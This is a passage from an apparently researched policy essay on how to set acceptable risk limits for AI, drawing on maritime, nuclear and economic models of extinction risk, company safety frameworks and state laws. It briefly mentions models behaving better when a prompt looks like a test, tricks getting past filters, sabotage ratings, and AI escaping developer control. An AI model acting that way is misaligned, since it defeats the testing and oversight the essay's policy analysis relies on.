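Shipping has the longest record of setting safety limits this way. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, describes its method, Formal Safety Assessment, as a way to balance safety against costs. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces the method partly to the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. The United Kingdom proposed the method for shipping in 1993, and the IMO approved guidelines in 2002. *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), calls it a useful tool for writing rules on complex safety issues.

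One test of an individual safety measure is its net cost per death prevented. Analysts subtract any money the measure saves from its cost, then divide by the number of deaths it should prevent. If stronger watertight doors cost $16 million, save $6 million in repairs and prevent two deaths, the net cost is $5 million per death prevented. Regulators would reject the doors if they valued a prevented death at $3 million and adopt them at $7 million, so updating that value can change which safety measures ships must have. Regulators could apply the same test to six months of safety work on an AI model. If the work costs $1.3 billion and removes a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, it costs $13 million per expected death prevented and would break even if regulators valued a prevented death at that amount.

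Shipping regulators use aviation's ratio of revenue to deaths to decide how many deaths a type of ship may cause in total. If airlines took in $4 billion in revenue per death, for example, a type of ship that took in $8 billion a year could cause an average of two deaths a year. The benchmark is strict because aviation is very safe. In this hypothetical example, it requires nearly 600 times as much benefit per death as the $7 million used to judge safety measures.

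Applying the ratio to AI would tie the limit to sales. An AI industry with revenues of $400 billion would be allowed to cause an average of 100 deaths a year, and if its revenues grew tenfold, it would be allowed to cause 1,000. Companies would again be able to loosen their limit by finding more customers. A developer that gave its model away would have no revenue and so would be allowed no risk, however much good the model did.

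Even in shipping, experts treat these numbers cautiously. Spouge and Skjong describe safety decisions as "complex judgements, which cannot be reduced to simple rules or criteria". They suggest that regulators could treat F-N lines for ships as guidelines that encourage efforts to prevent large disasters, rather than as rigid limits.

### Who gains and who loses

In the example, the $1.3 billion goes to the company and its customers, while the risk falls on everyone. An analyst who adds up gains and losses across society will miss this difference. Fischhoff supports weighing risks against benefits, but he objects to adding them up this way. If only the total matters, a technology can pass when it makes many people slightly better off and a few much worse off, as a landfill does when it takes hazardous waste from a wide area. It can also pass when a few people gain enormously and many lose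 a little.

Economists usually defend the total by saying that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but this principle doesn't require the winners to pay. Another reply is that losses even out over many decisions. Fischhoff doubts that people would see it that way. The losers may not know about the principle or agree with it, and even mild cynicism about how society distributes wealth would lead them to expect to lose repeatedly.

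He proposes instead that a technology's risk is acceptable only if the benefits outweigh it for every member of society. The AI release fails this test at the break-even point. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths imposes a risk valued at about 16 cents on each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Anyone who would gain less than 16 cents from having the model six months earlier is worse off, and that probably includes most people who don't use AI. Compensating everyone would use up the entire $1.3 billion.

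Fischhoff would also count reductions in other risks as compensation. An AI company that increased the danger of biological attacks could pay for disease surveillance or vaccine research. If this lowered everyone's overall risk of dying in a pandemic, the company could make non-users better off without sending them money.

Taken literally, "every member of society" would give each person a veto, and among 8.2 billion people someone will always lose. Fischhoff knows this and presents the rule as a starting point that allows compromises. If a technology failed the test, it could still go ahead, but its supporters would have to improve the trade-offs for the people it harms or show why it deserves an exception. If a technology passed, its opponents would have to explain why it should face a stricter standard. He also acknowledges that regulators cannot interview everyone and would have to rely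 on surveys of the trade-offs most people would accept.

Limits on individual risk protect those who lose out more simply, but Fischhoff criticises them for ignoring benefits. The same limit applies to a worker who chose to live beside a chemical plant for the cheap housing and short commute and to a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant arrived. In the US, an executive order directed agencies to compare total costs with total benefits, but a court ruling on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering cost when it decided what level of risk was acceptable.

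A regulator can combine the two approaches by setting a maximum individual risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and comparing costs with benefits only below it. The UK nuclear regulator's two limits work roughly like this, because an operator cannot use cost to justify a risk above the upper limit. Regulators can also make the maximum stricter for people who need more protection. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities face lower limits for risks to schools, hospitals and prisons.

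### Shrader-Frechette's defence

Shrader-Frechette accepts many of these complaints but blames the people who use the method. She describes it as a formal calculus that can represent almost any set of values. If a society cares about fairness, its analysts can give extra weight to risks that fall on people who don't share the benefits, or to any loss suffered by the worst off. In the AI example, counting such losses double would halve the limit to 0.5%. Analysts can also exclude an option before they calculate anything. For example, they could refuse to consider a food preservative known to kill people with diabetes, because it would violate those people's right to equal protection.

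She also argues that critics have to offer a better alternative. A society cannot save every life, so it needs some way to decide which safety measures to pay for. People who would rather rely on wisdom or intuition don't say whose intuition should prevail when people disagree. An individual can decide to drive a car without calculating anything, but a government has to combine the preferences of millions of people.

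Both arguments are strong objections to the claim that the method is useful only to people who want to maximise total welfare. One of her examples is weaker. She repeats the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's suggestion that analysts could assign a value of negative infinity to any outcome that violates someone's rights. With an infinite loss, *p\** is zero, so any option that could lead to that outcome is unacceptable. If releasing a model now carried a 5% chance of a fatal attack and waiting six months carried a 1% chance, both options would have a value of negative infinity. The calculation could not show that waiting is better, although people who believe in a right not to be killed still prefer a 1% chance to a 5% chance.

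The flexibility is also a weakness, because analysts can build any values they like into the calculation, and the result has no more authority than the values they chose. Two analysts can start from the same facts and arrive at limits of 1% and 0.5% only because they disagree about how much fairness matters.

### Opinions that look like arithmetic

Shrader-Frechette thinks the more serious problem is that analysts claim too much objectivity. She names Starr among the practitioners who called their own conclusions objective and dismissed their critics' conclusions as "subjective". A reader who sees "net benefit: $123.5 billion" may not realise that an analyst decided which options to include, whose losses to count and what a life was worth.

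A dispute over US limits on greenhouse gas emissions from cars and trucks shows how much these decisions can matter. Trump administration officials said that ending the limits would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, found that this figure left out all the benefits of the limits, and that by one of the EPA's own calculations, ending them could cost billions. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis that corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors, which turned the projected net benefit into a net loss of $670 billion.

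The EPA has made a similar choice about air pollution. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the agency will no longer calculate the economic value of better health when it sets limits. Leaving a benefit out of a comparison of monetary costs and benefits has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

The emissions dispute is also evidence for the method. Outsiders could find the missing benefits and redo the sums because the agency had published its calculation, which they could not have done if an official had only announced that the limits weren't worth keeping. But openness helps only if critics have the data and the time to check. An AI developer knows far more than its critics about what a delay would cost and what its model can do, and it has an interest in a high *B* and a low *L*.

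Shrader-Frechette's remedy is to have groups with opposing values each do their own analysis, which she says Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have done successfully. For an AI release, the developer and a group that opposes the release could each prepare an analysis using the same test results. If the developer's limit was 5% and the opponents' was 0.01%, a regulator could compare the two calculations line by line to see how much of the gap came from different estimates of the damage, how much from different alternatives, and how much from disagreement about whose losses should count.

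## Calculations when the possible loss is human extinction

A developer and its opponents can compare their calculations line by line only if both can estimate the damage in dollars. For an attack that kills 10,000 people, each side multiplies 10,000 by the value of a statistical life. For human extinction, the same method gives 8.2 billion times $14.2 million, or about $116 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year.

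### Why eight billion statistical lives don't add up

That total doesn't correspond to any amount people would pay or accept. The $14.2 million applies only to small changes in risk, where the amount a person would pay to avoid a risk is close to the amount she would want for taking it. The two amounts are very different for a 50% chance of death, because she might not accept that risk for any sum.

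The benefits are just as hard to add up in today's dollars. An AI powerful enough to end humanity might also make people many times richer, and an extra dollar means much less to someone whose income has already risen fiftyfold. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, whose value wage studies don't measure.

Economists who work on this question therefore compare welfare instead of money. Call the total welfare of the future *W*₀ if nobody builds the AI and *W*ₐ if somebody builds it and humanity survives. If extinction counts as zero and the AI carries a one-off extinction risk *d*, building it is worthwhile only if

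> (1 − *d*) × *W*ₐ > *W*₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

> *d\** = 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ

If AI made the future twice as good, *d\** would be 50%. If it made the future 10% better, *d\** would be about 9%.

### Jones's dilemma

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this formula to an AI that would raise consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone as soon as people start using it. The paper, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, appeared in a journal in 2024.

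The calculation requires a value for being alive. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which is $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Because the $10 million figure draws on the wages of people in dangerous jobs, the answer still depends partly on revealed preferences.

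The calculation also needs a figure for how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, which economists call the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

When curvature is above 1, welfare has an upper limit. With a curvature of 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the average American's welfare is already 6 out of a maximum of 7, so infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth. Jones discounts future welfare by 2% a year, half of which accounts for people's chance of dying. Total welfare is then 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so *d\** is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

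| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The limit falls steeply as curvature rises, and above 1 it hardly depends on how rich the AI makes people. At a curvature of 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and most economists assume a curvature above 1.

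The last column shows the results if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. At a curvature of 2, welfare with AI rises from 341.7 to 458, and the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%. Longer life has this effect because the ceiling doesn't limit its value, as it does for extra consumption. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A developer's case for accepting a high risk is therefore stronger if it relies on medical benefits rather than economic growth.

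In a simpler version of the model, society decides how many years to run the AI. Each year brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from growth. At a curvature of 1, that takes 40 years. The total risk of extinction is 1 in 3, and if humanity survives, people are 55 times richer. At a curvature of 2, society stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, society should never start, because the stopping point falls to five years of consumption and a year of life is already worth six. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and experts' estimates differ by far more than these two figures do.

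The same reasoning gives rich and poor people different limits. At a curvature of 2, the average American should be willing to start at any yearly risk up to 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. A single worldwide limit has to be wrong for many people, even if everyone has the same attitude to risk.

### The same formula with a limit thousands of times stricter

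*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses the same formula. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, its limit is 45% at a curvature of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and 0.001% at 2. The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table lists 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28%.

At a curvature of 2, their limit is more than 4,000 times stricter than Jones's. The main reason is that they set welfare to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that curvature, people already have 99.998% of the welfare that consumption can ever provide, so growth can add almost nothing. Faster growth can't explain the stricter limit, since it should make the limit looser.

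This starting point also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion at American levels. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much. Lowering the starting point to seven times the minimum makes a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's paper, and raises the limit to 7.8%. The two models then roughly agree, and the 0.001% figure doesn't show that the limit must be that strict.

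Growiec and Prettner's broader argument for spending more on safety is stronger, because it also holds at a curvature of 1, where their value of life is close to Jones's. They calculate that if AI brings a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove those risks.

They also doubt that a curvature estimated from individuals applies to humanity. Evolution may have made people more averse to a danger that threatens everyone together than to an equal danger that strikes people separately. Jones's model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, but he similarly concedes that many people would find the second much worse.

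### The deaths that a delay would allow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the formula to argue that much higher risks are acceptable. He considers only people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who would otherwise die soon.

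In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life and live about 1,400 more years. Building it raises life expectancy if

> (1 − *d*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Average life expectancy can rise even if most people die. If superintelligence were certain to kill 96% of people and gave the other 4% their 1,400 years, the average would still rise from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would call that acceptable. Bostrom doesn't present the 97% as a policy recommendation, and later versions of the model take into account that most people wouldn't bet their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left.

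The 97% also assumes that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom's next model allows a delay, during which safety work reduces the risk but people keep dying. Rearranging its formula shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

> (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the death rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is 9.8%. At that level of risk, another year of work would save about 2% of the population from an AI catastrophe, but about 2.5% would die during that year. So the option of waiting cuts the acceptable risk from 97% to about 10%. If the risk started at 20%, the wait would be a little over three years.

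Even a 10% threshold is too high, because the model overestimates how many people die during a short delay. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is about 0.76% of the world's population a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next five. With the actual death rate, the threshold falls from 9.8% to 3%, and the wait when the starting risk is 20% grows to eight and a half years.

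Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety research advances fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is often to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Bostrom also notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, nevertheless calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65.

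### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis, and including them can reverse the result. Suppose humanity would last another million years and benefit from AI throughout. A 100-year delay would forgo 0.01% of those benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. The same delay would be a disaster for people alive now, because nearly all of them would die before the benefits arrived.

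*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), by Damon Binder, finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept even higher risks. Safety research might therefore fail to reduce the total risk, because it could persuade such people to launch AGI sooner.

Most economic models include future people but discount their welfare. At Growiec and Prettner's rate of 3% a year, everything that happens more than 196 years from now counts for only 0.28% of total discounted welfare, if welfare stays roughly level. At a curvature of 1.5, their planner would therefore accept certain human extinction in return for AI, as long as extinction came at least 196 years later.

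One might expect that a lower discount rate would always make the limit stricter, since it gives more weight to what extinction would destroy. Jones finds that this is true only if AI does not lengthen life. The figures below are for infinite consumption and a curvature of 2:

| | Standard discounting | Much lower discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Death rate halved | 30% | 91% |

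In the top row, the limit would fall to zero if the discount rate did. In the bottom row, the limit rises to 91% because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. When people die less often, the population grows faster forever, so the benefits of AI in the model include an enormous number of additional people. Jones gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year. If AI doubled the length of every life, twice as many people would be alive at any time, and a planner who valued them all equally would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

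That argument depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If later researchers could build a safe version that lengthened life just as much, future generations would get nearly all of the benefit anyway. Launching early would gain only the years in between, which hardly matter in a future that long. People who care about future generations have good reason to wait, unless they think waiting would permanently close off the opportunity.

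### Hendrycks's objection

Anyone who counts future beings in the calculation must decide whether those beings have to be human. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks some people in AI companies would answer in a way that endangers everyone else. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) attacks total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total well-being of all beings that can feel. If AIs could be far happier and more numerous than people, a total utilitarian might prefer a universe full of AIs to one with humans in it.

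Hendrycks worries that developers might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of an enormous future population of happy AIs, though he doesn't claim that many of them want humanity to die out. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI would be morally superior. This is one person's guess, but even a small group could matter if its members made the decisions.

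A small change to the formula shows how much this belief matters. Let *V* be the value of a world in which AI has replaced humanity. The highest acceptable risk becomes

> *d\** = (*W*ₐ − *W*₀) / (*W*ₐ − *V*)

With Jones's figures of 341.7 and 325, the limit is 4.9% if *V* is zero. It rises to 40% if *V* is 300, and any risk is acceptable if *V* is 325 or more. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and choose very different limits because one of them doesn't regard human extinction as much of a loss.

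The best reply comes from a commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter points out that an AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, rather than try to maximise the well-being of humans or AIs. *V* could then be close to zero even for someone who cares about AIs as much as about people, so a total utilitarian also has strong reasons to prevent the kind of catastrophe that most safety researchers worry about.

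Another commenter objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners would have disliked them too. Hendrycks's alternative, which gives more weight to beings we are closer to, also has uncomfortable results. According to the same discussion, a paper on his theory gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

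The essay weakens the calculations by Jones and Bostrom less than it first appears to, because neither calculation gives any value to happy AIs that replace people. Someone who shares Hendrycks's concern can set *V* to zero and still use the formula. But his argument is a good reason to make developers state the value they give to human survival, since a company that published only its final estimate could hide this assumption.

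### Compton's three in a million

Few people have stated a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of human extinction. The most famous example is attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project. In 1942, physicists on the project worried that the bomb's heat might start a nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the planet. Compton is said to have decided that he would stop the work if the probability was above about three in a million. The calculations gave a slightly lower figure, so the work continued.

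There are good reasons to doubt this story. It comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In his memoir, published three years earlier, Compton wrote that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. He was demanding near-certainty and gave no number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. In a 1946 report that supports Bethe's account, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy it would lose and did not calculate odds.

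Even if Compton did choose the number, we don't know why. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed several times that many people on an average day, so a planner who counted only living people could have justified a much higher limit, while one who counted future generations might have found three in a million far too high. The figure is evidence that a physicist might refuse to continue over a very small risk, but it doesn't show how to choose a limit for AI.

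### Kent and the particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. Two groups of physicists used this evidence to calculate upper limits on the probability of a disaster.

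The physicist Adrian Kent criticised how people had interpreted these limits in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million, which is compatible with as many as 120 expected deaths in a world population of six billion. The other group's most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment on the grounds that it would probably kill no more than 120 people.

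These were upper limits, so the true risk could have been far lower or zero. The second group also had theoretical reasons to think a disaster was impossible, and it found those reasons convincing on their own. Kent objected to the claim that limits based on cosmic rays were enough without those reasons.

Kent then asked what probability of extinction would be consistent with existing radiation policy. Even without giving any value to future generations, the limit was about 1 in 10^15 per year, or around six expected deaths per million years. Counting future people, or giving extra weight to avoiding catastrophe, would make the limit many times stricter.

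Kent's conversion into expected deaths is a useful check on any proposed threshold for AI. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction means 82,000 expected deaths at today's population. His limit of 1 in 10^15 is harder to apply to AI. It comes from another field's rules, so it has the same weaknesses as the limits copied from nuclear power and aviation. It was also proposed for a physics experiment, which society could do without more easily than the new medicines AI might produce.

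### What happens when waiting is an option

Bostrom's 97% and Kent's 1 in 10^15 differ so much mainly because Bostrom counts enormous benefits, while Kent applies a radiation standard that leaves out the collider's benefits. Among the calculations that count benefits, the results depend most on assumptions about how quickly extra wealth loses its value, whether AI lengthens life, and what happens if nobody launches it now. Jones and Bostrom both discuss the last of these, but their most striking figures assume that the alternative is never having AI.

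It is easy to change that assumption in Jones's model. Suppose that a completely safe AI with the same benefits would be ready in ten years:

| Assumptions | Limit if the alternative is no AI | Limit if the alternative is safe AI in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature 1.01 | 35% | 6.4% |
| Curvature 2 | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Curvature 3 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Curvature 2, death rate halved | 29% | 5.8% |

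Every limit falls, and the highest ones fall most. Curvature and longer life still matter, but much less, because a ten-year delay forfeits only part of AI's benefits. If the delay would remove only some of the risk, the right-hand column shows roughly how large the reduction must be to justify waiting. At a curvature of 2, for example, society should wait if that would lower the risk from 5% to 3%, but not if it would lower it only to 4%.

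These limits are still far looser than anything regulators allow in other industries. Even the lowest, a 0.8% chance of extinction, equals about 66 million expected deaths. People who find that unacceptable can give more weight to future generations, or reject the idea that greater wealth and longer lives can justify a risk to everyone's survival. Better estimates of growth or death rates would not settle whether to do either.

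## Leaving the limit to the judgement of developers and regulators

Calculations of an acceptable extinction risk differ so widely that a regulator could reasonably conclude it is too early to fix a number. The alternative is to leave each release decision to professional judgement. The leading AI companies already work this way, and the laws that govern them mostly allow it.

### Why wait for a number

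A formula can use only quantified evidence, and much of what developers know about a model is not quantified. Testers may notice that a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, or that a new trick gets past a filter that stopped all earlier ones. An expert can treat either observation as a reason for caution without converting it into percentage points. Ziosi and colleagues similarly consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

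Developers can also test today whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, whereas nobody can observe the yearly probability that AI causes a pandemic. When the test results are unclear, a company can err on the side of caution. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

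A numerical limit set too early might also be hard to remove. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, says that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon and leave people exposed if they wait. The report favours letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. A numerical limit could follow once there is more evidence.

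Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. This is true, but developers still need a limit. If better safeguards cut a risk from 1% to 0.1%, somebody has to decide whether 0.1% is low enough to go ahead.

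Capability thresholds can be hard to test too. Anthropic considers its threshold for automating AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The company revised the details in April 2026 and again in July, and its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

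### What the companies promised and what they wrote

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could decide what "intolerable" meant. Twelve have since published safety frameworks, but six others that made the same promises, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not when researchers checked.

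The current frameworks of three leading developers describe the worst harms very differently:

| Company | Harms covered | When the company accepts a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The most severe, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | When its leaders judge that the benefits justify the risk |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | When safeguards are sufficient for the model's level of capability, with a safety margin |
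| Google (April 2026) | "Severe harm", with no definition | When safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level" |

None of them states an acceptable probability.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, automatically counts a model as acceptable if it reaches none of the company's capability thresholds. A model that does reach one is acceptable once its remaining risk is acceptable, which is circular. Google lists factors to consider, such as how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models, but doesn't explain how to combine them. It concedes that its assessments will often involve some "subjective analysis".

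OpenAI has two definitions of severe harm. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with new laws, but it still calls its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would be severe under the newer framework but not under the older one. OpenAI also says that it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it presumably has some figures, but it does not say how high a probability it would accept.

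Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version (2023) had the same aim and included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a list of its own plans and a more demanding list of what the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable", so nobody outside the company can work out how much more risk the new policy allows than the old one did.

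Google and Anthropic both let competitors' behaviour affect how much risk they accept. Google considers that a release adds little risk if similar models with weak safeguards are already available. Ziosi and colleagues point to a precedent in European transport, where a new system may not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. This works for railways because existing railways are safe, but the same rule would allow a dangerous AI model whenever an equally dangerous one was already on the market. Anthropic has two protections against this. It must acknowledge when a model's total risk is significant, even if the added risk is small. When an argument about added risk is a major factor in a decision, the chief executive cannot approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

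### Twelve frameworks, scored

In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published an assessment of all twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each company on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the rest scored below 10%. Meta did best because it listed specific outcomes that it would try to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but nothing for loss of control. These all describe severity, but no company combined a severity with a probability or described how it had decided what to tolerate. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on this.

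The low scores aren't evidence that the companies released dangerous models, because the researchers assessed published promises rather than internal practice. Anthropic has also since replaced the policy they read. The researchers took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and several people worked on both papers. That framework rests on the assumption that a company should state a probability and a severity. Someone who prefers professional judgement would expect companies to fail that test and would not be troubled by it.

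Other results are harder for that person to dismiss, because they concern the capability thresholds and safeguards that are supposed to make a numerical limit unnecessary. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for defining their capability thresholds in measurable terms. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users get past them.

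The assessment also reports that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The researchers could see the change only because the draft was specific, and they would have had nothing to compare if it had just promised to keep risks "acceptable".

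### What the laws ask for

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explain why the risk is acceptable at each stage. They must leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The Code also calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but these may be in words, and it sets no maximum. Each company therefore still chooses its own limit, but it has to justify the choice to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

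California's law, SB 53, is more specific about severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. On likelihood, the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A 1 in 100 chance of 51 deaths would probably qualify and a 1 in a trillion chance probably would not, but the law does not set a threshold between them.

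California's approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The bill New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. This would have limited the likelihood of harm, but again without specifying a number. Later amendments brought the New York law closer to California's.

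These laws define how severe a harm must be to count, but not how likely it may be before the risk is unacceptable. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives companies a reason to commit to as little as possible. A court could recognise when a company has broken a promise to keep the risk below 1 in 100,000, so a company that says only that it "may consider" a pause is much less likely to be fined.

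In October 2026, the White House and some leading AI companies also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is voluntary and so does not create a legal limit on risk. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### How low is "low"?

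Anthropic publishes more about its decisions than the law requires, so its reports are a good test of how professional judgement works. Every three to six months, its experts assess the risks of its models and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

The reports mostly express risk in words. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model "Very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had no plans to release a powerful internal model, but it wasn't slowing development broadly. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models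 to improve safety* (2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

So a company can hold back without a numerical limit. But readers can't tell how large a risk led to the pause, or how much larger "low" is than "very low". British intelligence analysts use a scale on which "highly unlikely" means a 10% to 20% chance, which is higher than any nuclear regulator would accept for a meltdown.

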